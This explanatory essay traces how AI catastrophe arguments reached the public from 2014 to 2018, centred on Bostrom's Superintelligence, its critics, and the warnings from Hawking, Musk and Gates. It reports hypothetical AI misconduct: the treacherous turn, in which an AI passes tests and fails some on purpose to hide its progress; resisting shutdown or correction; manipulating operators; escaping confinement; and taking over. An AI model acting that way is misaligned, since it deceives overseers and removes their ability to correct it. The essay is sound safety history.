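# How popular books and blogs brought AI catastrophe arguments to the public, 2014 to 2018

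## What was the argument, and who was making it before 2014?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Mathematicians, novelists and a few philosophers wrote about the idea for decades without much public attention. Between 2014 and 2018 it reached a mass audience through *Superintelligence*, a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, through popular blogs, and through warnings from famous people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

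The argument is about human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI that most people met in those years was narrow, so a chess program could not search the web and a search engine could not play chess. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do most intellectual or economic tasks about as well as a person, though surveys define it in different ways. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers on the subject use a machine's "goals" to mean the outcomes its choices tend to bring about, whether or not it has feelings or wishes.

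### The argument in five steps

Versions differ in detail, but most of them rest on these claims.

1. Human-level AI is possible. Brains are physical things that think, so other physical things could presumably think as well, much as aeroplanes fly without being birds. This step carries no date. In a *New Yorker* essay of October 2013, which the Oxford Martin School reposted, the psychologist Gary Marcus put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast at under two decades and his own at twice that or more. They disagreed only about the wait.

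2. It could become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly. Designing AI is itself intellectual work, so a machine as good at it as its makers could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The hypothesis that this loop would soon carry AI far past human ability is the intelligence explosion. Raw speed would also help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's main authors, imagined a mind running a million times faster than a brain. It would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, according to the passage that the sceptic Michael Shermer quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

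3. Capability does not bring good goals. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Take a strong chess program and reverse the sign of its scoring rule. The same search that found the best move now finds the worst one, with no loss of skill.

4. Most goals give reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown. This is instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals would seek the same means. A chess robot that can act in the world will win more games with more computing power, and none at all once somebody has switched it off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pushed the example further, to a chess robot that might want to build a spaceship.

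5. So a system with slightly wrong goals could be fatal. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, gave a homely case in an October 2013 review, Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*: tell a superintelligent machine to make us happy, and it might wire electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything into paperclips because that is its only goal, makes the same point.

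The control problem, which most people in the field now call alignment, is the problem of building a very capable AI that does what its makers want.

Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering whom Shermer quoted, judged the risk improbable, though not impossible, because it depended on a series of conditions. We would have to build human-level AI, it would have to understand its own workings, improve itself, and start consuming resources "accidentally or maliciously", and we would have to fail to pull the plug. If these five steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all five is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

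But the independence is exactly what the two sides dispute. Winfield treated the grab for resources as one more accident that has to happen. Anybody who accepts step 4 sees it as the ordinary result of competent planning towards nearly any goal, so it adds hardly any improbability once a machine is capable enough. (Nor is 3% a comforting figure when the outcome is extinction.)

Marcus raised a different objection to step 4. He found it glib to presume that a machine smart enough to play chess would want a spaceship, since Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had shown no interest in acquiring anything. But Deep Blue could choose only among chess moves, none of which could acquire anything, so its behaviour is weak evidence about systems that plan in the wider world. Marcus conceded that goals might change once machines could reprogram themselves.

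### Sixty years in small rooms

Nobody thought of all five steps at once. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced them through a century of essays and novels and concluded that the ideas developed slowly as they passed from person to person. He found that the novelist Samuel Butler had warned in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, and that the mathematician Alan Turing had said in 1951 that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

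The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1959 and named it in a 1965 paper on what he called the ultraintelligent machine. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good opened the paper by tying the survival of man to the *early* construction of such a machine, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He went on to call it the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition expresses the control problem, but the organism.earth collection leaves it out when it quotes the sentence.

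By 1970 Good had worked out why the off switch might not save anyone, in a passage that Muehlhauser later reproduced. The machine could recommend its own operators and have them paid well, pick older men who would not fear for their jobs, replace them with robots, and then ridicule its opponents. Good advised watching the machine's "motivation", as one should with politicians. The passage covers step 4 and much of step 3, more than forty years before the bestseller.

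In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge described a coming moment, the "Singularity", when smarter-than-human machines would make change so rapid that the human era would end. He thought Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also thought that locking the machine up would fail. He argued that a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would surely, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape.

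Much of the discussion that followed took place on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both developed ideas there that they later published. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private, so for a time outsiders could not read the most detailed debate on the subject.

### Three popular versions that were not quite this one

The public heard warnings about dangerous machines in these years, but seldom in the five-step form. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote the most prominent one, *Why the future doesn't need us*, for *Wired* magazine in 2000. He had become uneasy in 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and got part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled him most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. It describes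 people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. These people never deliberately hand power to the machines or lose a fight with them.

Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (molecule-sized machines) can all copy themselves, and that they put mass destruction within reach of individuals who have nothing but knowledge. AI was only one of these three dangers, and he did not discuss machines with badly specified goals. The nearest he came to step 4 was quoting the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Karin (2000), replying that July, noted "a lot of buzz" about the essay and a CNN segment. That attention went to Joy's argument and seems to have done little for the one Good had begun.

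Kurzweil had the larger readership, and he was optimistic, so a reader who knew about superintelligence in 2010 had most likely heard it described as a good thing. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) became a New York Times bestseller, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018). Kurzweil accepted steps 1 and 2 with enthusiasm. On the remaining steps, he held that an open free-market system gave the best chance of AI that shares human interests. Baum thought that Kurzweil acknowledged the risks but that his overall tone was "dangerously optimistic".

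Yudkowsky was working on the dangers of AI, for a much smaller audience. In 2000 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened, with Yudkowsky as its researcher and the aim of building a "friendly AI" before anyone built a hostile one. It later sold its brand and yearly conference and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog sponsored by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, where AI risk became a standing topic. Readers usually came upon the argument there among hundreds of posts on how to reason, which must have put off most of the less patient ones.

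### The experts look, and the newspaper reports it

Mainstream AI researchers first examined the argument seriously in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

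Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism among panellists about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, in which people can no longer direct powerful AI. The subgroup on these questions wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to share "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". But panellists agreed that more work on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The panel resisted step 2 of the five steps and the conclusion. Pueyo cites a later account that the meeting took the eventual arrival of human-level AI for granted. The chairs' summary contains almost nothing on orthogonality or instrumental convergence, and it lists the fear of losing control among the themes of popular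 novels and films.

The argument reached the front page of The New York Times in July 2009, in a story whose experts mostly did not believe it. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), John Markoff reported that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligence and worried instead about criminals with AI tools, robots that kill autonomously, and job losses. Horvitz compared the talk among technologists to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven.

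In a neighbouring field, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow was also unconvinced. In *The Singularity*, a 2009 post on the blog Computational Complexity, he wrote that the article read like bad science fiction, and he rejected step 1 because he believed people think in ways computers never can. He also described a conversation with David McAllester, a member of the panel. Although the panel was sceptical overall, McAllester was sure that a self-improving "AI chain reaction" would come, possibly within a couple of decades.

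Institutions studying these risks formed slowly. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, with AI as a main topic. In August 2014 the press was still remarking on how few such places existed, and it named two, CSER and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, according to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014).

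### Barrat's book, and why 2013 was not 2014

James Barrat, who made documentaries for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in October 2013. The title echoes Good. Barrat had set out to write something close to a celebration of AI. On WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), he recalled that the novelist Arthur C. Clarke changed his mind by telling him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, and that something more intelligent would steer it instead. He also kept noticing what he called the five-minute problem, in which experts would lecture for most of an hour on the promise of AI and mention in the last five minutes that it might destroy us.

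Barrat, a journalist, based the book on interviews and has said openly that most of its ideas came from others, chiefly Yudkowsky and Omohundro. All five steps of the argument appear in some form. Marcus thought the central idea was Omohundro's claim that self-preservation and the drive for resources may be inherent in any sufficiently intelligent goal-driven system, and concluded that Barrat was right to raise the question. Baum, who disclosed that he knew Barrat and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, praised the book's clarity but complained that only about half a chapter dealt with what anyone could do. Peter (2014), blogging about *Our Final Invention*, was less impressed. He found Barrat less rigorous than Yudkowsky and not curious enough about why so many experts disagreed, and he expected the book to change few minds.

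Barrat's book did get attention, including the *New Yorker* essay, a C-SPAN event, a *Washington Post* column and a long radio interview. In *Our Final Invention?*, the interviewer, Miller (2013), still felt obliged to admit that the subject sounded like "the ravings of a crank". Baum had written in October that AGI was "essentially never in the news". The book did not get a second wave of attention. Pueyo's chronology, which runs to August 2015, lists Kurzweil's and Bostrom's books as New York Times bestsellers but has no entry for Barrat.

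One explanation is that the technology had improved. Bart Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, later wrote in undated slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings in 2009 came from outside the field and struck researchers as alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of those researchers had shifted, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. This explains the difference between 2009 and 2014 well, but it explains much less about the nine months between Barrat's book and Bostrom's, since the progress Selman had in mind was already under way when Barrat published.

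Celebrity endorsement is the more popular explanation for why *Superintelligence* became better known than *Our Final Invention*, but it needs a qualification. When Musk tweeted about Bostrom's book in August 2014, he also recommended Barrat's, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported. His endorsement came within weeks of *Superintelligence*'s publication but ten months after that of *Our Final Invention*. Bostrom also had an Oxford chair and Oxford University Press behind him, while Barrat had a career in television. By that summer, Hawking and three fellow scientists had already published their own warning. Timing and standing look like the most likely causes, but this is an inference from the order of events, since nobody appears to have compared the two books' sales or asked their readers.

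## What did Superintelligence say, and how was it reviewed?

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. The book opens with a fable about a flock of sparrows that decides to find an owl to help build nests. One fretful sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame owls first, but the flock flies off to look for an owl egg anyway. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, which proves very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

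Superintelligence has fifteen chapters and 44 pages of endnotes. Between them, Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had already covered all five steps of the argument, but Bostrom put the steps in order and worked out many of the details. He also spent about half the book on what people could do about the danger, a subject on which Baum had found Barrat's book thin.

### From human level to a single winner

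Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence: AI, copying a whole human brain into software, improving human brains with drugs or genetic selection, connecting brains to computers, and making networks and organisations work better. He expected only slow gains from the routes that still rely on biological brains, so most of the book is about machines.

Bostrom claimed to know little about when advanced AI would arrive. In one calculation, he considered whether a fast enough computer could produce human-level intelligence by rerunning the evolution that had produced it in humans. Assuming about 10²⁵ neurons in the animal world and a billion years of evolution, he estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in a year. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about 3 × 10¹⁶. Computing power had been growing tenfold every 6.7 years, so another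 century at that pace would barely reach the bottom of the range. A human designer could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Bostrom could not tell whether that would cut the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. He concluded that nobody could learn much about timing this way.

The argument depends more on the "takeoff", the step from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom put the speed as a fraction:

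rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, the result is exponential growth.

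Bostrom also worked through a case with faster growth, in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I while intelligence, I, rises. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c, so dI/dt = cI. He chose c so that I doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. He set the system's own effort equal to I, and at the crossover it has grown to match c. From then on, dI/dt = (c + I)I, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times as capable 17.9 months after the crossover, and at 18 months I becomes infinite. Bostrom noted that physical limits would stop this growth before then, and offered the model only as an illustration.

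Bostrom gave reasons, but no data, for expecting recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) to fall. He argued that once a program works at human level, its owners can buy more computers and run more and faster copies. A system with the comprehension of a ten-year-old and a computer's reading speed might also master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. He admitted that the shape of the curve was "not yet well characterized". He wrote that a takeoff "will likely be explosive", but twelve pages later he wrote that nobody could exclude a slow one.

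A fast takeoff may leave one project without rivals. Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for "complete world domination". He looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that second place trailed first by one to 60 months. He then imagined a project that takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the crossover. So even a takeoff lasting a year could produce a single winner.

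The winner's actions would depend on its goals. Bostrom relied on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, and on instrumental convergence, the idea that most agents would seek some of the same means whatever their final goals. His list of these means is survival, resources, better thinking, better technology, and the preservation of the agent's own final goals. A machine with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

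### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well can fail completely as a safeguard. A system with bad goals will also behave well if it understands its situation, because that is how it gets released. It may fail the harder tests on purpose to hide how quickly it is improving. It turns on people only once they can no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

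Bostrom imagined the years before a dangerous AI is built. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone fires at civilians, engineers respond with smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. Everyone concludes, from good data, that smarter AI is safer AI, and the people who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Then somebody builds a system smart enough that the pattern reverses, which Bostrom summed up as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Such a system need not want to survive. It might accept being switched off, or malfunction in a way that reassures its makers, if it calculates that they will then trust a successor with similar goals.

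In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), a philosophy blogger called this the most important chapter in the book and described its form of argument as "interesting", with quotation marks and a question mark. That reaction is understandable, because if safe and unsafe systems both pass the test, passing is no evidence of safety, and no number of passes could reassure someone who believes the argument. But this applies only to systems that can already plan around the test, and only to evidence from behaviour. Bostrom also discussed inspecting the machine's internals, using tripwires to scan its plans for the first intention to deceive. He warned that some neural networks might be too opaque for this, and gave that as a possible reason to avoid them.

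### Limiting what it can do, or choosing what it wants

One of the two kinds of remedy Bostrom discussed, "capability control", limits what a system can do. Its makers can confine it, give it incentives to behave, keep it weak, or install tripwires that shut it down. He considered capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", since a superintelligence might persuade its keepers to release it, and one careless project could undo the work.

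"Motivation selection" means giving the system goals that make it safe even when nothing restrains it. The obvious method is to write the goal down, and much of the book's fame comes from its examples of how that goes wrong. An AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent grins. Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't make the paperclip maximiser safe either. If it is told to make exactly one million, it makes them and then builds ever more computers to recount them, because it can never be perfectly certain that it has succeeded. A target of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 fails for the same reason.

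Bostrom preferred what he called indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a way of finding the goal and leave the system to work out the content. For instance, they might tell it to achieve what we would have wished if we had thought long and hard. He did not claim to know how to write that in code. He recommended more analysis, a network of thoughtful donors and researchers, and a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

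### Hedged, but not evenly

Bostrom wrote in the preface, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." The full endnote to that sentence is "I don't know which ones." He also apologised for an "unsightly smudge" of words such as "possibly", "might" and "it seems", though he had placed each one deliberately. He said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the experts he cited on timing gave too little probability to late dates. Chapter 8, on whether the default outcome is doom, offers "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that catastrophe is a plausible default.

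Bostrom qualifies his claims most when discussing whether and when machines will reach human level, and less after that. He writes that if a superintelligence with one of the faulty goals gains a decisive strategic advantage, "it is game over for humanity". The last chapter compares humanity to small children with a bomb, and Bostrom expects that "some little idiot" will press the button. He thinks his book is likely to be seriously wrong, but that the alternatives are worse, including the common view that people can safely ignore the subject for now.

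Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, observed in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that Bostrom never gives a probability for catastrophe. Davis inferred from the tone that Bostrom must think it is at least one half. Another reader who took the preface literally could infer a much lower probability.

### An academic book on a bestseller list

The New York Times ranked *Superintelligence* seventeenth among best-selling science books for August 2014. That is more modest than "New York Times bestseller" suggests, but very unusual for a university press book about machine goals. Musk's tweet about the book came that month, and Bill Gates recommended it the following March. Bostrom's acknowledgements thank Musk for discussions, along with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, so Musk, the book's best-known endorser, knew its ideas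 before the public did. Sam Altman, soon to be a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Translations into many languages followed. No reliable sales figure seems to be public.

Bostrom wrote Superintelligence for an earlier version of himself and feared that this was "a narrow demographic". Newspaper reviewers complained about the prose more than the thesis. The Financial Times found it opaque in places but was convinced that society should start work on the problem. The Telegraph called it hard to read but worth the effort. The Guardian's reviewer recalled that predictions of human-level AI had already failed in the 1960s, but advised against dismissing the possibility. The Economist thought much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still found it valuable.

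### Would it really happen so fast?

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, concluded that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can go on ignoring superintelligence. For that, Bostrom only had to show that the danger is real enough to study now, which a reader can accept while still doubting a sudden takeover. Brundage wrote that the book "hardly settles the issue" of takeoff, and he gathered three objections from other people.

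The first objection came from Hanson, Yudkowsky's old blogging partner. He held that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good parts, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project could not improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Bostrom had partly anticipated this. He agreed that followers copy leaders, but argued that a leader can get too far ahead to copy, and that an AI has no disgruntled employees to leak its secrets. He could also answer the point about there being no single place to improve by saying that extra computers improve every part of a system at once, though rivals can buy computers too.

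Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book chapter by chapter on LessWrong, doubted that effort speeds up progress as much as Bostrom's formula implies. She found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them. Funding is only a rough measure of effort, but if the link is that weak, a machine that adds its own effort at the crossover might not speed up progress much.

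Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, questioned the book's view of recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. Bengio suggested that AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing difficulty, and that human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Computers might then end up as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. Edward Moore Geist, a historian of nuclear weapons, reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI research in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015. Both men expected recalcitrance to rise steeply. Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff can hold if recalcitrance stays constant or rises slightly, but not if it rises exponentially. He had conceded that nobody knows how recalcitrance will change,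 so the disagreement was largely about which assumption to favor.

Davis thought the equations were part of the problem. He called the first three chapters the best survey of the subject he had seen, but objected that Bostrom then treated intelligence as a single quantity with no practical upper limit. Davis argued that running faster only saves time, since a machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do if it is given ten times as long. Wilks (2019) made a related point in a lecture at Gresham College, saying that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks they are intelligent. Bostrom had granted that his equation was "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure intelligence, and that better quality of thought does not follow straightforwardly from more computing power. But Bostrom's argument is stronger than Davis's on the question of waiting,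 because it is about a race, in which the slower competitor cannot wait.

Davis also doubted that so much intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom had written that a modest improvement in brains gave humans control of the planet, and that gorillas now depend on us. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us what a person is to a mouse, or only what an elephant is to a mouse. Bostrom offered a takeover scenario, in which the AI needs just one pliable human accomplice to mix some chemicals, to illustrate how it could happen, but the scenario does little to show how likely that is.

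### Would it be so hard to make it good?

Davis's main complaint was that Bostrom treated intelligence as achievable but ethics as extremely hard, when Davis thought ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people must understand what they consider moral, and he did not see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult. He proposed choosing a group of admirable dead people, since living ones could be manipulated, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

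The book contains a reply. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", Bostrom wrote of the machine that wires up our pleasure centres, but it would still pursue the goal in its code and care about what we meant only where that was useful. A swindler can likewise understand honesty without being honest. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered Davis along the same lines. Davis's rule is a simple case of indirect normativity, because it defines the standard by reference to people's judgements. Davis and Bostrom differed on whether an AI's standard should go beyond those judgements. Davis preferred the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, to anything a superintelligence might work out for itself, in case it decided that the world would be better without us.

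Bostrom and Davis also differed, less obviously, about timing. Bostrom feared that a weak system could not grasp human values and that a strong one would not let anyone install them. Davis's rule needs a period in between, when the system understands morality well and people can still change the system. That period might last years in a slow takeoff but would hardly exist in one that took a few days, so much of their disagreement about ethics depends on their disagreement about speed.

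Davis also wanted an off switch buried inside the machine that would cut the power or, "if you want something more dramatic", set off a small grenade. Bostrom would answer that somebody has to know when to press it, and an AI planning a treacherous turn gives no sign. Yet Davis was more willing than Bostrom to stop AI research. He had no objection to rules that would halt it far short of human intelligence, though he did not expect them to be needed soon. Bostrom thought the chance that everyone would stop was "almost negligible".

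Brundage complained that the book's advice for society was too vague to act on. Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but Bostrom said little about which technologies those were or how to do it. Bostrom also wanted rival projects to collaborate, but did not explain how competing companies would come to invest in each other.

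### Does it matter whether the machine has a mind?

John Searle reviewed the book in the New York Review of Books in October 2014 and rejected its starting point. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his view, a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives except those that people read into it, so it makes no sense to fear that it will want to destroy us.

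Bostrom had set aside the question of consciousness in chapter 2 because he was interested in the effects a superintelligence would have. In an endnote, he wrote that Searle was disputing a theory of the mind, which had nothing to do with what AI systems could accomplish. That seems right, because a program that picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips is dangerous if it picks well, whether or not it is conscious.

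Searle's view does challenge another part of the book. Bostrom insisted on counting the enormous numbers of digital minds that could one day exist when he estimated how much humanity stands to lose. He also worried about "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious simulations of people and then destroys them. If Searle was right, neither the digital minds nor the simulated people would really have minds, and the stakes would be smaller, though they would still include everyone alive and all their descendants.

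### Sober form or strange content?

People who worked on AI risk later disagreed about why the book broke through. One explanation was that an unusual idea had arrived through normal channels, since an Oxford professor wrote a careful book, a university press published it, and serious papers reviewed it. Somebody who had worked at MIRI in 2014 replied that the tone was academic but the contents were about as close to science fiction as possible. In this person's view, Bostrom discussed wild scenarios far more freely than most people who later wrote introductions to the subject, and who try much harder to sound normal.

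*Superintelligence* describes extreme scenarios calmly, and the calm is part of the effect. In the takeover chapter, Bostrom writes that nanofactories making nerve gas or "mosquito-like robots" might spring up from every square metre of the globe, though he tells the reader not to fixate on the details. A few pages later, he works out how many stars a civilisation could reach. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, the interviewer was drawn to the lucid prose "calmly outlining unprecedented urgencies".

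Neither the strange ideas in Superintelligence nor its academic form probably explains its success alone. Barrat had already stated the ideas openly, with less hedging, and hardly anyone outside the field read the academic treatments in conference papers and at least one edited volume. Bostrom combined the two, which may be why the book worked, although two comparisons are not much evidence. The academic form probably also helped by giving the famous people who wanted to warn about AI that summer something respectable to recommend.

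## How much did famous names matter?

The first famous warning of 2014 appeared more than two months before Bostrom's book. The Huffington Post published it on 19 April, according to Pueyo, and The Independent ran a slightly different version on 1 May. Hawking wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The article, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), started from the new Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

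Hawking and colleagues discussed autonomous weapons and lost jobs before Good's intelligence explosion. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They did not explain why control should be difficult, so a reader would have learned the first two steps of the argument and its conclusion, but nothing about orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

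They had a good comparison, though. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, would we reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on"? They thought people were treating AI more or less this way.

### Whose aliens?

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, wrote in a footnote to *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) that the comparison was Russell's, but that people would probably credit it to Hawking because he was the most famous of the four.

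The Independent's headline opened with Hawking's name and mentioned none of his three co-authors. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* introduced the piece as a warning from "the world's most famous physicist" and named the others further down. Some people who copied out the alien passage credited all four authors, including Wei, in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, and an AI institute, in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). Nothing in the article itself showed that the passage was Russell's.

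The headlines left out Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI, which weakened the argument's credibility somewhat. A sceptical reader could reasonably have wondered what a cosmologist knew about AI.

### Musk, Hawking again, and Gates

Musk sent two tweets on 3 August 2014. In one he recommended *Superintelligence* and wrote that we need to be "super careful with AI", which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable that we were. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.) *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced both tweets, neither of which mentions robots. The Independent's headline, *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than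 nukes'*, omitted the word "potentially", though the article included it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Twitter users shared or favourited the recommendation thousands of times.

On 24 October Musk spoke at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, where an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was close to being ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has the transcript. Musk said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", meaning AI. He was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish". Then he said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." In the stories, he added, the man with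 the pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it "doesn't work out".

Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had given the warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk's sentence began "If I had to guess". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* described the oversight as a way to stop machines from enslaving humanity, whereas Musk had talked about people being foolish. Musk's image of summoning a demon matches Bostrom's argument in the magician's overconfidence, but a demon is malicious, and a paperclip maximiser can do harm without malice.

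Hawking made his best-known statement on the subject on 2 December 2014, in a BBC interview about his new speech software. Intel had built the system, and Swiftkey had supplied a program that learned his habits and suggested his next word. When the BBC asked about this basic form of AI, he replied, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

The headline of the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* leaves out the word "full" before "artificial intelligence" and Hawking's view that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful. A shorter BBC summary, *Stephen Hawking*, mentions "many benefits". Hawking also talked about terrorists' use of the internet and his robotic voice, which he refused to change because it had become his trademark.

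Hawking worried that full AI would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back, so that they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". This combines step 2 of the argument with a point about the pace of evolution that is closer to Samuel Butler in 1863 than to Bostrom. For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that we would stay in charge for "a decently long time". But Carpenter also expected full AI within the next few decades and granted that a machine cleverer than us might conceivably destroy us, so he disagreed with Hawking more about the odds of catastrophe than about whether it was possible.

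Bill Gates joined Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in voicing concern on 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and Gates put himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He wrote that machines would at first do many jobs for us without being superintelligent, which should be good if we managed it well, and that the worry would come a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned. A week earlier, he had told the magazine Backchannel that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down", according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015).

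Musk was less consistent about the date. In November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared, he put the risk of a serious disaster five years away, or ten at most. But in his own Reddit session two months later he wrote that "the timeframe is not immediate", as TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity Should Be Concerned About This* (2015) reported.

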